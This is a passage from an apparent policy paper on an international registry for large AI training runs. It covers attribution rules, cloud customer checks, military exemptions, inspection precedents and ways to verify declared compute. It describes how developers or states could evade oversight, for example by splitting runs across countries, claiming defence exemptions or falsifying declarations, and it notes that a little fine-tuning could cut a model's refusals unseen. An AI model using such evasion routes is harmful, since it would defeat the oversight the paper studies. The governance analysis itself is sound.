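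A subsidiary may not have the information. The engineers in A might know the number of chips but not what the parent plans to do with the model. EU tax law requires a subsidiary in this position to ask its parent, file whatever it has, and tell the tax authority if the parent refuses. A registry could require the same, and a refusal would itself be useful information.

The tax timetable would be too slow for training runs. Groups have a year after the end of the financial year to file, and the authorities usually have another three months to share the reports.

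Space law lets the states involved in a launch choose which of them reports the satellite. Under a 1975 convention, a satellite can have several launching states, including the one that launches it, one that arranges the launch, and one that provides the launch site. They have to agree on which of them will register the satellite and send its details to the UN. All the launching states remain liable for damage the satellite causes, whichever one registers it.

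This flexibility means that sometimes nobody registers the satellite. UN figures have put the share of registered spacecraft at about 88%. In 2007 the General Assembly recommended that, when states have not agreed in advance, the state where the launch took place should contact the others to settle who registers the satellite. C, D and E could use the same method for a run split equally among them, but they would need a deadline and a state that has to act if it passes.

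### An order of tests for training runs

A registry could combine these precedents by taking the parent rule from tax and the ordered tests from aviation:

1. The state where the ultimate parent has its headquarters declares the run, if it is a member.
2. If it is not, the member state where the developer is incorporated declares it.
3. If neither state is a member, the member state hosting the largest share of the computation declares it, and counts the whole run.

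In the example, B would declare the run. If B were outside the treaty, A would declare it. If A were outside too, C, D and E would have equal shares, and the treaty could assign the duty to the country where the chips started first. The agency could also move to the next test if a member repeatedly failed to declare its companies' runs, as the tax rules allow.

This would produce one declaration in nearly every case where at least one of the five states had joined. But the declaration would be less accurate at each step, because A knows less about the run than B does, and C may know only what its data centre charged the customer.

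Host countries might also resist the last test. Wen (2026) observes in *US chip curbs put South-east Asia's data centre ambitions to the test* that South-East Asia has attracted investors partly because it is willing to do business with both the United States and China. If Thailand had to declare Chinese runs that China itself had not declared, some customers would look for a country outside the treaty. The host could reasonably ask for something in return, such as easier access to chips.

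### What a compute provider can see

A host state that has to declare a run depends on the compute provider for information. The provider can count chip-hours from its billing records, but confidentiality clauses keep it from looking at exactly what a customer does, according to *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023).

The operator of the data centre in C would know that its customer had used 33,000 H100s for eight weeks, but the bill would be the same whether the chips ran at full speed or half speed. At full speed they would have done about 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is over the threshold, and at half speed 8 × 10²⁵, which is under it. Heim and colleagues therefore treat billing data as evidence of what a customer could have done, and as possible grounds for a closer look.

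This suggests a partial remedy for the split run. If providers had to report any customer who could have exceeded the threshold, C, D and E would each receive a report, even though none of them hosted 10²⁶ FLOP. They would also receive many reports about customers who had not trained anything that large. A developer who used six countries instead of three would still go unreported, since its chips in each country could not exceed 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP even at full speed.

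Providers often have more than billing data. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers, large and small, and found that many already collect technical data about how their clusters and individual machines behave, to run them better. Providers could also ask customers to declare what they are doing and check the answer against these data.

It is unclear how well this would work against a customer trying to hide a training run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that software can recognise AI training when customers cooperate, but that nobody has systematically tested it on customers who disguise their work. The software is also less accurate when a run is spread over several providers. A data centre's power consumption is even less informative, since a climate simulation can use power in much the same way as a training run.

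The provider may not know who the customer really is either. If the group in the example rented through a different subsidiary in each country, the three data centres would have three apparently unrelated customers. To connect them, somebody would have to compare the lists and find the same ultimate parent named on each.

### Rules on identifying cloud customers

Banks have to check who their customers are and who owns them, and several researchers and governments have wanted cloud companies to do the same. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a version for AI in which providers would verify a customer's owners, key staff and stated purpose before renting out large amounts of computing power. It notes that a customer turned away by one provider can get around the check by dividing the work among others or going to another country.

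The United States came closest to adopting a general rule. A January 2021 executive order required the Commerce Department to propose regulations that would make American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers, according to the text hosted by Justia (2024). The department's proposal, published three years later, would also have imposed monitoring and reporting duties and covered foreign resellers of American cloud services, according to Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence*.

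The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) objected that customer checks are costly, especially for small businesses, and do little to reduce abuse. The proposal had not become law by March 2025, according to AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. It rested partly on President Biden's order on AI, since revoked, and is unlikely to become law in that form. It would not have covered the run in the example if local companies with no American link owned the data centres.

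According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the US Commerce Department's position from 2009 was that renting out computing power did not count as an export. American law could therefore stop a Chinese company from buying certain chips but not from renting the same chips in Malaysia. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) narrowed this gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) says the aim is to prevent companies from getting around the restrictions through data centres in third countries.

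Under the rule, an exporter needs a licence to supply advanced chips if it knows they will go to a data centre that provides a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The United States has in effect chosen the parent rule, so a Chinese company gains nothing by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore.

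The rule applies above 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's top speed by the bit length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. At half their top speed, those chips would need more than eight years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. The American rule therefore covers much smaller customers than a registry with a 10²⁶ FLOP threshold would.

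The rule also adds up computing power across "linked data centers", meaning sites that share resources and work as one through a network. Three linked sites providing five million units each would together exceed the limit. A treaty could copy this to deal with the split between C, D and E, but it would have to specify whether sites count as linked when they belong to different companies and only the customer connects them.

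Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which the rule describes as having "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Shipments to companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports them.

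The rule covers computing power that customers can use, whether or not they train models with it, and the information goes only to the US government, so it does not create a register of training runs. But it gives data centres around the world a strong reason to find out who their customers' parent companies are, which is what an international registry would most need from them.

The rule may change, since the public can comment until 19 January 2027. Congress may also act. The House voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 for a bill to treat remote access to chips much like exporting them, and the bill was with the Senate in August, according to Caijing. Host governments have some influence too. CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026) reports that Malaysia advised data centre operators not to serve seven companies on an American blacklist. The advice concerned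 sanctions, but a government that can advise data centres on whom to serve could also ask them who is training what.

### Which company in the group files

If companies filed directly, the agency could accept a company's form without first deciding which state the company belongs to. The treaty would still have to specify which company must file. In the example, it could be the subsidiary in A that carried out the run, the parent in B that ordered it, or one or more of the three providers that supplied the chips.

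The EU's AI Act puts the duty on the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. This rule works for products, which have to carry someone's name, but it would not identify anyone if a corporate group kept the model for its own use.

If only a subsidiary has to file, the parent can choose one with little money. A fine of 3% of turnover would be €600,000 for a subsidiary with a turnover of €20 million, but €600 million for a group with a turnover of €20 billion. The agency should therefore base fines on the whole group's turnover, whichever company files.

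If only the parent company has to file, the treaty could not make a parent in a non-member country report unless that parent also wanted to sell models or buy chips in a member state. The Metals Company used an American subsidiary to get around its seabed contracts, which shows how readily a corporate group will act through whichever of its companies has the lightest duties.

A safer rule would put the duty on every group company that ordered, paid for or carried out the run, and let any one of them file for all. Each would be liable until one of them filed. States that launch a satellite together are in a similar position, except that here one company could act without waiting for the others to agree. In the example, A's courts could fine the subsidiary even if B refused to cooperate. The same rule would cover two unrelated developers who train a model together.

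Direct filing moves the problem from states to companies, but also makes it smaller. If the parent and the subsidiary both file, the agency gets two forms about one run and can merge them. If each wrongly thinks the other has filed, both can be punished, which gives the companies a reason to check. Governments that make the same mistake don't face that penalty.

A state still has to collect the fine, and if the developer must send its own government a copy of the filing, someone has to decide which government that is. The group could send copies to all five governments, but C, D and E would then learn the plans of a company that only rents computers from their businesses. The ordered tests could determine which government gets the full copy, and the host countries might receive only the location, dates and number of chips.

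## Government and military training runs

When an army trains its own model, one government plans the run, owns the computers and signs the declaration. The attribution rule would identify which state had to declare the run, but its officials might prefer to keep the run secret from other countries. Governments also hire companies to train models, adapt models that companies already sell, and see some models before the public does. A filing rule would work differently in each of these cases.

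### Four kinds of run

The first kind is a state project on state computers. In Switzerland, two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre openly trained Apertus, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens and released it in September 2025. Training took 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the usual estimate of six FLOP per parameter per token. An intelligence agency with enough chips could train a similar model in secret.

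A direct-filing rule written for companies would not cover either project. A rule that also applied to public bodies would formally cover them, but a ministry that files with the agency is in effect making a state declaration. The official who signs takes orders from the government that wants secrecy, and fining the ministry would only move public money around. A state declaration fits this case better, although nobody outside the government could confirm it.

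A company may also train a model under a classified contract. In the United States, disclosing classified information without permission can be a crime, and the company can lose its security clearance. The company would therefore not report the run unless national law allowed it to do so despite the contract. The government decides what is classified, so it can lawfully report the run if it chooses to.

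Armed forces can instead adapt a commercial model. Suppose the hypothetical developer has declared its run of 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and an army later trains the finished model on 100 billion tokens of classified documents. If the model has 400 billion parameters, the extra training takes 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP, or half of one per cent of the original computation. At a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, only the original run would have to be reported under either route. The European Commission treats someone who modifies a model as a new developer only if the modification uses more than a third of the original computation. The original developer may not know about the adaptation. In 2024 Chinese researchers, some from the army's Academy of Military Science, described a military model they had built on Llama, which Meta lets anyone download.

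Finally, a company may keep a model for internal use and show it only to its own government. The government might not declare the run because the model gives it an advantage, or because the company never told it about the run. Direct filing would reveal the run if the duty to report began with training, but not if it depended on a plan to sell the model, as it largely does in the EU. Direct filing adds the most in this case, unless officials classify the model and forbid the company to mention it.

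| Kind of run | Direct filing | State declaration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State project on state computers | Covers it only if public bodies must file | Covers it, but no outsider can confirm it |
| Company run under a classified contract | Fails unless national law overrides the contract | Covers it if the government is willing to reveal it |
| Commercial model adapted for military use | Catches the original run, usually not the adaptation | The same |
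| Internal company model shared only with its government | Catches it if the duty begins with training | Catches it if the government knows and is willing |

### The Pentagon's contracts

These distinctions matter more because the leading American developers work with the armed forces. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office, CDAO (2025), awarded contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Each was worth up to $200 million, or $800 million in all, which is modest for companies that build data centres costing billions.

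The contracts matter mainly for the cooperation they set up between AI companies and the Pentagon. The news site The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages of contract documents through a lawsuit. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, reports that the companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting". The Pentagon now uses tools based on these prototypes on its classified networks.

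The Pentagon also asked OpenAI for a special model with "minimal refusal rates", according to *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026). OpenAI says it rejected this wording and that the final contract leaves it out. A government lawyer confirmed that a document containing the wording was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. Whichever account is right, a developer can make a model refuse less often with a little extra training, far below a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, so a registry of large runs would not show that such a model existed.

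In May 2026 eight companies agreed to put their technology on the Pentagon's networks for secret and top-secret work. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026) names them as SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The list includes developers and several of the largest compute providers, so the companies that might check a declaration also work for the military.

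Anthropic was missing because it had insisted on limits on the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use them for "all lawful purposes". The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk and by September had moved about 90% of its classified work to other suppliers, according to Vincent (2026), *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. Anthropic challenged the designation in court. A developer that reported a classified run abroad against the Pentagon's wishes could expect at least as harsh a response.

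Most of this work has involved using or adapting commercial models. At the end of August 2026 the Pentagon introduced ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government, according to TechRadar's *Pentagon rolls out ChatGPT and Grok built for 'warfighter needs'*. The Pentagon has also discussed training military versions on classified data, in a data centre cleared for secret projects, according to Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*. The Decoder adds that the Pentagon would own the data, company staff would need security clearance to see it, and tests on unclassified data would come first. Such training would combine two of the four kinds, because a company would be adapting its commercial model in secret.

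The US government also sees some models before release. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme in which developers give officials access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before trusted partners get them, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The National Security Agency runs the classified tests, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). Later that month, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the administration had approved, as O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*.

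However, the 30 days come after training, too late for an advance declaration. The scheme also leaves out models that developers never plan to release. Mills (2026) used more than two dozen sources to report on such models in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. If the United States joined a registry based on state declarations, it would need a law requiring developers to report these runs to its own government.

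China's armed forces also buy AI from private companies and universities, under a policy called military-civil fusion. No comparable collection of contracts with the leading Chinese developers appears to be public, so other governments would have to judge which Chinese runs were military without that evidence.

### Where existing rules draw the line

Under Article 84 of the Euratom treaty, in *Provisions for the Encouragement of Progress in the Field of Nuclear Energy*, inspectors may not discriminate according to what nuclear material is for. Their checks stop only once an operator is "specially" processing the material for defence, and they do not cover processed material that the armed forces have placed in a military establishment. Uranium that may later go to a submarine therefore stays in the accounts until processing for defence begins. In 2005 the Court of Justice took a broader view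 of the military exemption, holding in a case about a naval training reactor in Greenwich that the treaty as a whole does not apply to military uses of nuclear energy.

The narrower rule in Article 84 would work quite well for AI. A developer would declare the original run of a general-purpose model, and the exemption would begin when someone started adapting the model for defence. But the rule would be less useful if an army trained a model from scratch, because the whole run could count as special processing.

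Paragraph 14 of the IAEA's template inspection agreement for countries without nuclear weapons lets a state take nuclear material out of inspection for a military use other than weapons. The negotiators had submarine reactors in mind. The state must tell the IAEA about the activity and confirm that it will not use the material in nuclear explosives or break an earlier promise of peaceful use. The state and the IAEA then agree on how long the exemption lasts. The state must keep the agency informed of the total quantity and composition of the exempt material, and normal checks resume when the material returns to peaceful use.

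The agency has no say over the military activity and learns nothing classified about it. This was deliberate, as the IAEA's director general had first proposed requiring its governing board to approve such exemptions, according to the Vienna research centre VCDNP (2023).

No country used the paragraph in the template's first half-century. Australia's plan to acquire nuclear-powered submarines with American and British help then made it controversial. IAEA's *INFCIRC/1293* records speakers' objections that the plan would send a large amount of weapons-grade uranium to a country without nuclear weapons, outside the agency's checks. Rauf (2023), a former IAEA official, regretted that the board had missed a chance in November 2021 to start consultations on checking naval fuel and on whether to close the "loop hole". States may accept a clause easily while nobody plans to use it, but armed forces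 would probably want to use an exemption in an AI treaty from the first day.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require the five nuclear-weapon states it recognises to accept inspections. In December 1967 the United States and Britain offered to accept them anyway at civilian sites, which helped to persuade West Germany and Japan that the treaty would not put their industries at a disadvantage. The other three states later made their own offers. The American agreement with the IAEA excludes only facilities "associated with activities with direct national security significance".

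The US government decides which sites the IAEA may inspect. By December 2020 it had listed more than 250 facilities licensed by its civilian nuclear regulator as open to inspection, according to the NRC's *U.S. – IAEA Safeguards Agreement*. The IAEA had inspected 12 of them since 1980 and was collecting accounting data from four. All the listed facilities were eligible, so the exclusion does not explain these low numbers. The agency probably saw little point in spending money on inspecting civilian plants in a country that already had nuclear weapons.

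The EU's AI Act exempts AI systems that people sell or use "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is an army or a company. A general-purpose model that OpenAI sells to both the public and the Pentagon stays under the Act. The exemption refers to systems, while the duty to notify concerns models, so lawyers could dispute whether a large model that a company trained only for an army is exempt. The company might have no duty to notify anyway, because it would not be putting the model on the ordinary market.

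The Chemical Weapons Convention has no military exemption. Members had to declare their chemical weapons, the plants that made them, and the laboratories and test sites built mainly to develop them. Armies may still make small amounts of nerve agent to test gas masks and antidotes, but the state must declare the laboratory, the quantities and what it used them for. A 1998 United States law lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, although the treaty contains no such right.

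The United States, Russia and China all joined this treaty, so major powers will sometimes report military work to an international body. But they had agreed to give up the weapon, and a member with nothing to hide lost little by opening its laboratories. None of the three has offered to give up military AI.

### Would an exemption empty the registry?

The wording of the American nuclear exclusion would create a large loophole in a registry of training runs. At least eight large AI and computing companies have agreed to work on the Pentagon's classified networks, so the US government could plausibly say that nearly all of these companies' biggest data centres are "associated" with national security. A government that wanted to hide a civilian run could also sign a small defence contract with the developer and claim the exemption.

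An exemption for government and military runs would leave out the runs that rivals most want to know about, even if states used it honestly. China has more reason to worry about a model for planning cyberattacks than about a new shopping assistant. If the registry listed only the shopping assistant, Chinese officials would learn little from it and might resent having to declare their own companies' runs.

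No major power is likely to join a registry that exposes its military plans. Declaring every classified training run would show a rival how much computing power the armed forces have, when a new model might be ready and perhaps which data centre to attack. The nuclear-weapon states kept their military sites out of inspection for similar reasons, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty might not exist if other countries had insisted on inspecting those sites.

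Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, call this a tradeoff between transparency and security. They assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work and that future treaties may have to cover it. They think states could verify rules on computing in data centres after about five years of serious effort, but that rules on AI-enabled weapons would still be hard to verify. The prospect of verifying data centres is mildly encouraging for a registry, because large training runs happen there, whoever orders them.

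A full exemption for military training runs seems worse than a limited one, because it would reward governments for moving work into the military. But requiring full declarations would probably keep the United States and China out of the registry.

### Declaring a run without its purpose

Under a compromise suggested in paragraph 14, states would declare the existence and size of a military run but not its purpose. On the form, a state might report only that it will carry out one exempt run in March and April on 30,000 H100s, using between 5 × 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP. It would leave out the site, the data and the intended use.

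Even a form this short would help the agency account for chips. If the state had 100,000 registered H100s, the exempt run would account for 7.2 × 10²⁵ of the 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP they could do in eight weeks, and the agency could compare the rest with civilian declarations. If the state left the run out, 30,000 chips would appear idle. The state could still hide other work in the exempt total, so other members might want to limit the share of its chips that it could report this way.

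The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1988 to give each other similar notice of every long-range ballistic missile launch, including the date, launch area and landing area, at least 24 hours ahead. But both sides could detect a launch anyway and wanted to avoid mistaking a test for an attack. A training run is much easier to hide, so a government would have less reason to announce it.

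The state would have to file the reduced form, since a contractor could not lawfully send it and a ministry would be acting for the state anyway. Companies could still file directly for the original runs of commercial models and for models they kept in-house. The treaty would need a provision that a later defence contract does not cancel the original filing. If a military model were later sold to civilians, its developer would file a full declaration, much as exempt uranium comes back under inspection.

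Better technology might eventually let states reveal more without giving away secrets. Baker and colleagues include military limits among the rules that states might one day verify while keeping models, data and code confidential. A device might, for example, intercept the traffic between chips and check it against the declared use. Harack and colleagues propose a data centre that both sides have examined, where software could check sensitive information without showing it to either side. Nobody has yet built such a system for rival armies, and it would have to withstand intelligence agencies' attempts to break into it.

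A simpler step would need no new hardware. The state could write a full description of the run, keep it in a safe, and send the agency only a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that software computes from the text. Changing a single word of the description would change the hash. If a dispute arose years later, the state could show inspectors the description, and they would recompute the hash and compare it with the one on file. A match would prove that nobody had rewritten the description since the state filed the hash, but not that the description was true.

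## Who lets inspectors in after a declaration

A hash settles a dispute only if the state lets inspectors see what is in the safe, and many other entries in a registry are hard to check without a visit. Suppose a developer declares the hypothetical run of 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP at a data centre in Ohio. The run should take eight weeks, but satellite images of the building's heat suggest it ran at full power for sixteen. The agency wants to read the logs, count the chips and talk to the engineers.

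If an American developer declared a training run directly to the agency, the agency would ask the developer for a visit. Euratom's inspectors can get an order from the EU's Court of Justice when a company refuses, but a world agency would probably have no such court. It would have to turn to the American government, which would need a warrant from an American judge. If the United States had declared the run, the agency would ask the government first. The government would then ask the developer and, if necessary, seek a warrant.

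| Arrangement | Whom the agency asks | Who may refuse | Who orders entry | What follows a refusal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct filing, with powers like Euratom's | The developer | The developer, until the court rules | The agency's own court | Sanctions on the developer |
| Direct filing, with no international court | The developer, then its government | Either of them | A national judge | A penalty under national law, or a complaint against the state |
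| State declaration | The government | The government, or the developer until a judge rules | A national judge | A finding against the state, and sanctions if other members agree |

Whether a company or a state files the declaration determines whom a world agency would first write to for access. If that request were refused, the agency would usually depend on the developer's home state to get inspectors in, whoever had filed.

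### Iraq's undeclared buildings

Iraq accepted IAEA inspections in 1972. In the 1980s, inspectors went to the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad about twice a year to check the reactor fuel Iraq had declared, and they found nothing missing. They did not see the buildings at Tuwaitha where scientists were learning to enrich uranium, or the much larger enrichment plant Iraq was building at Tarmiya.

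Critics later asked why nobody had made spot checks elsewhere. An essay in an IAEA volume replies that inspectors "are not international police". They could request a special inspection if a state's information looked inadequate, but they could not search a site without permission. Iraq would have resisted, and the inspectors would have needed the backing of the IAEA's governing board and possibly the UN Security Council. This is a fair account of the law, but the agency never used its right to request a special inspection in Iraq.

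Inspectors got much wider access in Iraq only after it lost the Gulf War in 1991 and the Security Council required it to let them in. That June, a team near Fallujah photographed trucks driving off with enrichment equipment while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. Reporting by operators directly to the international body would not have exposed the nuclear programme sooner, because the state ran both the declared reactors and the secret plants.

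### North Korea's refusal

North Korea gave the IAEA its first declaration in May 1992, saying it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in one operation. Inspectors took samples at the declared plant, and the laboratory results suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium several times. The agency suspected that the country had not declared all its plutonium. It asked for more information and for access to two sites that seemed to store nuclear waste, according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*, but North Korea refused.

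On 9 February 1993 the IAEA's director general formally requested a special inspection. North Korea refused again, and in March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April the board found that North Korea had broken its inspection agreement and referred the case to the Security Council. A week later the IAEA said it was willing to consider arrangements to protect any military aspects of the two sites. On 11 May the Council called on the country to comply and asked the director general to keep consulting with North Korea, as a letter published by the United Nations (1993) records.

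Those steps took 91 days. An eight-week training run that started on the day of the request would have ended five weeks before the Council acted. The Council imposed no sanctions. A 1994 deal with the United States froze the plant but put off the question of the two sites, and the special inspection never took place.

Still, the inspectors had caught the false declaration using samples from a plant that North Korea itself had opened to them. Besides reporting the breach, the board told the Security Council that the agency could not verify that North Korea had diverted no nuclear material (IAEA, 1993). An AI agency could likewise report that a state had prevented it from finding out whether a secret run took place, without having to prove that one had. Baker and colleagues suggest going a little further, with rules that make refusing to cooperate a violation in itself and let other states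 presume that the refusal hides a worse one.

### The Additional Protocol

In May 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that a state can sign in addition to its ordinary inspection agreement. The state then has to declare more, including every building on a nuclear site and nuclear research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can ask to enter any building on a nuclear site with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if they are already there for another visit. They can also wipe surfaces and test the dust for traces of uranium or plutonium.

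Under these rules, inspectors at Tuwaitha could have asked to see the building next door. The equivalent for AI would be a right to enter every hall on a data-centre campus. Otherwise an operator could show inspectors 20,000 declared chips while 20,000 more ran in the next hall. The dust test has no good equivalent, since an operator can erase a log far more thoroughly than it can clean a building.

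Under the Additional Protocol, inspectors still need the state to let them in, and a state can choose not to sign it. As of June 2025, 144 states allowed such visits, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the later of MIRI's two draft treaties. Iran twice applied the Protocol without ratifying it, and both times stopped during disputes with other governments.

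### Getting a warrant in the United States

The American constitution protects companies from unreasonable searches, so Congress had to decide how inspectors from the OPCW, the chemical weapons agency, would enter private plants. The agency notifies the American government before a routine visit, 48 hours ahead for plants handling Schedule 2 chemicals and 120 hours ahead for plants handling less dangerous chemicals. The government then asks the plant's owner to agree to the inspection.

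If the owner refuses an inspection, the 1998 law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention requires the government to get an administrative warrant. The government has to show the judge that it chose the plant in a reasonable way, but it doesn't need to suspect the owner of anything. Under the law as passed, an owner who refused faced a civil penalty of up to $25,000 a day, and anyone who did so knowingly could go to prison for up to a year. The civil penalty would be a weak threat to an AI developer, because eight weeks of refusal would cost $1.4 million, which is small next to the price of a large training run.

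The Convention also lets any member demand a challenge inspection if it suspects another of cheating. The executive council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. If the owner of an American site refuses entry, the government needs a criminal search warrant, which requires probable cause to believe that the search will turn up evidence of a violation. This could be a serious obstacle for AI. A foreign intelligence service might know about a secret run but be unwilling to tell an American judge how it found out, and the heat from the building in Ohio might not be enough to get a warrant. No member is known to have requested a challenge inspection since the Convention took effect in 1997, so nobody knows how well the procedure would work.

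An American developer would have the same constitutional protection whether it filed its declaration with the international agency or with its own government. A registry could avoid many disputes over inspections by requiring developers to consent to them in advance, for example when they register a data centre or apply for an export licence for chips.

Inspectors on a challenge visit work under managed access, so the inspected state can limit what they see if it tries to satisfy their concerns another way. It may cover equipment, log off computers or limit inspectors to a few rooms they choose at random. At a chemical plant, inspectors can still look at the tanks and pipes. In a data centre, they could still count the chips, but with the computers logged off they could not tell what the chips had been used for.

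Congress also let the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and barred samples taken in the United States from being sent to a laboratory abroad. The Convention does not allow reservations to its articles, so other members could reasonably object to both rules. A similar law for AI would let the president close any data centre to inspectors and would force the agency to analyse logs and saved copies of models within the United States. China would presumably claim the same rights.

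The challenge procedure in MIRI's draft is faster but easier to block. A state would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours, and inspectors could meanwhile search people and vehicles leaving it. But the United States and China could each veto an inspection of their own sites. The draft also caps these inspections at 20 a year in any one country.

### Checking what the chips did

Physical inspections need less new technology than any other part of AI verification. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart describe inspectors who would count the chips in a data centre and install cameras to make sure none left. They think such access can often make up for monitoring technology that does not exist yet. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also rates physical inspection as feasible now, but warns that it is labour-intensive and cannot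 provide continuous monitoring.

The draft treaty would keep monitors on site permanently, possibly including human inspectors. It compares this to American nuclear power plants, each of which has two resident government inspectors. The agency's staff would examine a run's code and data under supervision. The data centre would log their access, and they could not take storage devices or data away. Military and intelligence sites might get more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors.

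The agency could refuse to let a run start if the developer withheld its data, and the owner of a group of chips would have to switch them off if the agency could not verify what they were doing. The agency would not need a warrant to inspect, because the developer could not train without its approval. A registry that requires only notice is a milder design, but its lack of this power is a real drawback.

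Inspectors can't tell what chips did by counting them, so Scher and Thiergart suggest repeating part of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust. Suppose the developer in Ohio saved its model at 10,000 points during the run, and inspectors randomly picked ten of the stretches between saves. A cluster of 100 H100s could repeat those ten stretches in about 11 days. The inspectors would have a 65% chance of picking at least one false stretch if the developer had falsified a tenth of the run, but only about a 10% chance if it had falsified a hundredth. Even if all ten stretches matched perfectly, inspectors would not know what caused the extra eight weeks of heat, because the chips could have done other work after the declared run.

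*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to check for undeclared work. A device on the cable between the data centre and the outside world would record a hash and the time of everything that passed through. If inspectors later had doubts, the operator would have to show that its declared work accounted for the recorded traffic. Like the chip monitors and power sensors that Baker and colleagues describe, this device requires somebody to let technicians in to install it and to let them return to check it for tampering.

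These methods check only declared computers, so they would not detect a data centre that the agency doesn't know about. The fingerprinting paper explicitly leaves that problem aside. Finding such a data centre would fall mainly to informants and intelligence agencies.

Whether intelligence agencies could find a hidden data centre depends heavily on its size. According to the draft treaty, they could probably find one with 10,000 H100s, but it is unclear whether they could find one with 1,000. A single hidden site with 1,000 chips would take about three years to complete the Ohio run. Twenty such sites working together efficiently could finish it in eight weeks.

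The technical literature offers less on who would let the inspectors in. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which classifies verification methods, assesses only their technical feasibility and leaves out legal and sovereignty problems. That scope is reasonable, but a method that works technically may still be useless if a government can keep the inspectors out.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed that every leading AI company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, which would need no treaty. The evaluators would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. Amodei compared them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, and committed Anthropic to the plan immediately. Agreements with authoritarian governments would come later.

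In October Anthropic gave inside access to a team from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic has also hired the consulting firm Accenture for this kind of evaluation, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in it over five years. Evaluators can observe models during training and speak directly to employees, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

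People in that position would probably notice if the company left a large training run out of a registry. They would also see some of the facts a registry needs. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives "compute or training information" as an example of sensitive material that the company can show evaluators but not the public.

Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. But EconoTimes notes that the company can require METR to remove certain sensitive details. If those details included a training run's FLOP total, outsiders could not compare METR's report with the company's declaration.

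Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, is too socially close to Anthropic, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. The last point seems the most serious for a registry, because a developer with a run to hide could end the arrangement. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Anthropic also pays Accenture for its evaluation work, though Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. Bank supervisors don't have these problems, because they work for a regulator and the bank can't remove them.

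Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) is more positive about embedded evaluations, but warns that they "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore the evaluators' findings.

Legislation could solve some of the access problem. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists evaluators inside companies among five principles for a future law. The Massachusetts Senate has passed a requirement for independent evaluators to test the most capable models for catastrophic risk. The House version lacks this requirement, and the two chambers have until 5 January 2027 to agree (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*). Even if the requirement becomes law, it would cover testing finished models, which is much narrower than watching a company train one.

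### Dishonest companies and protective governments

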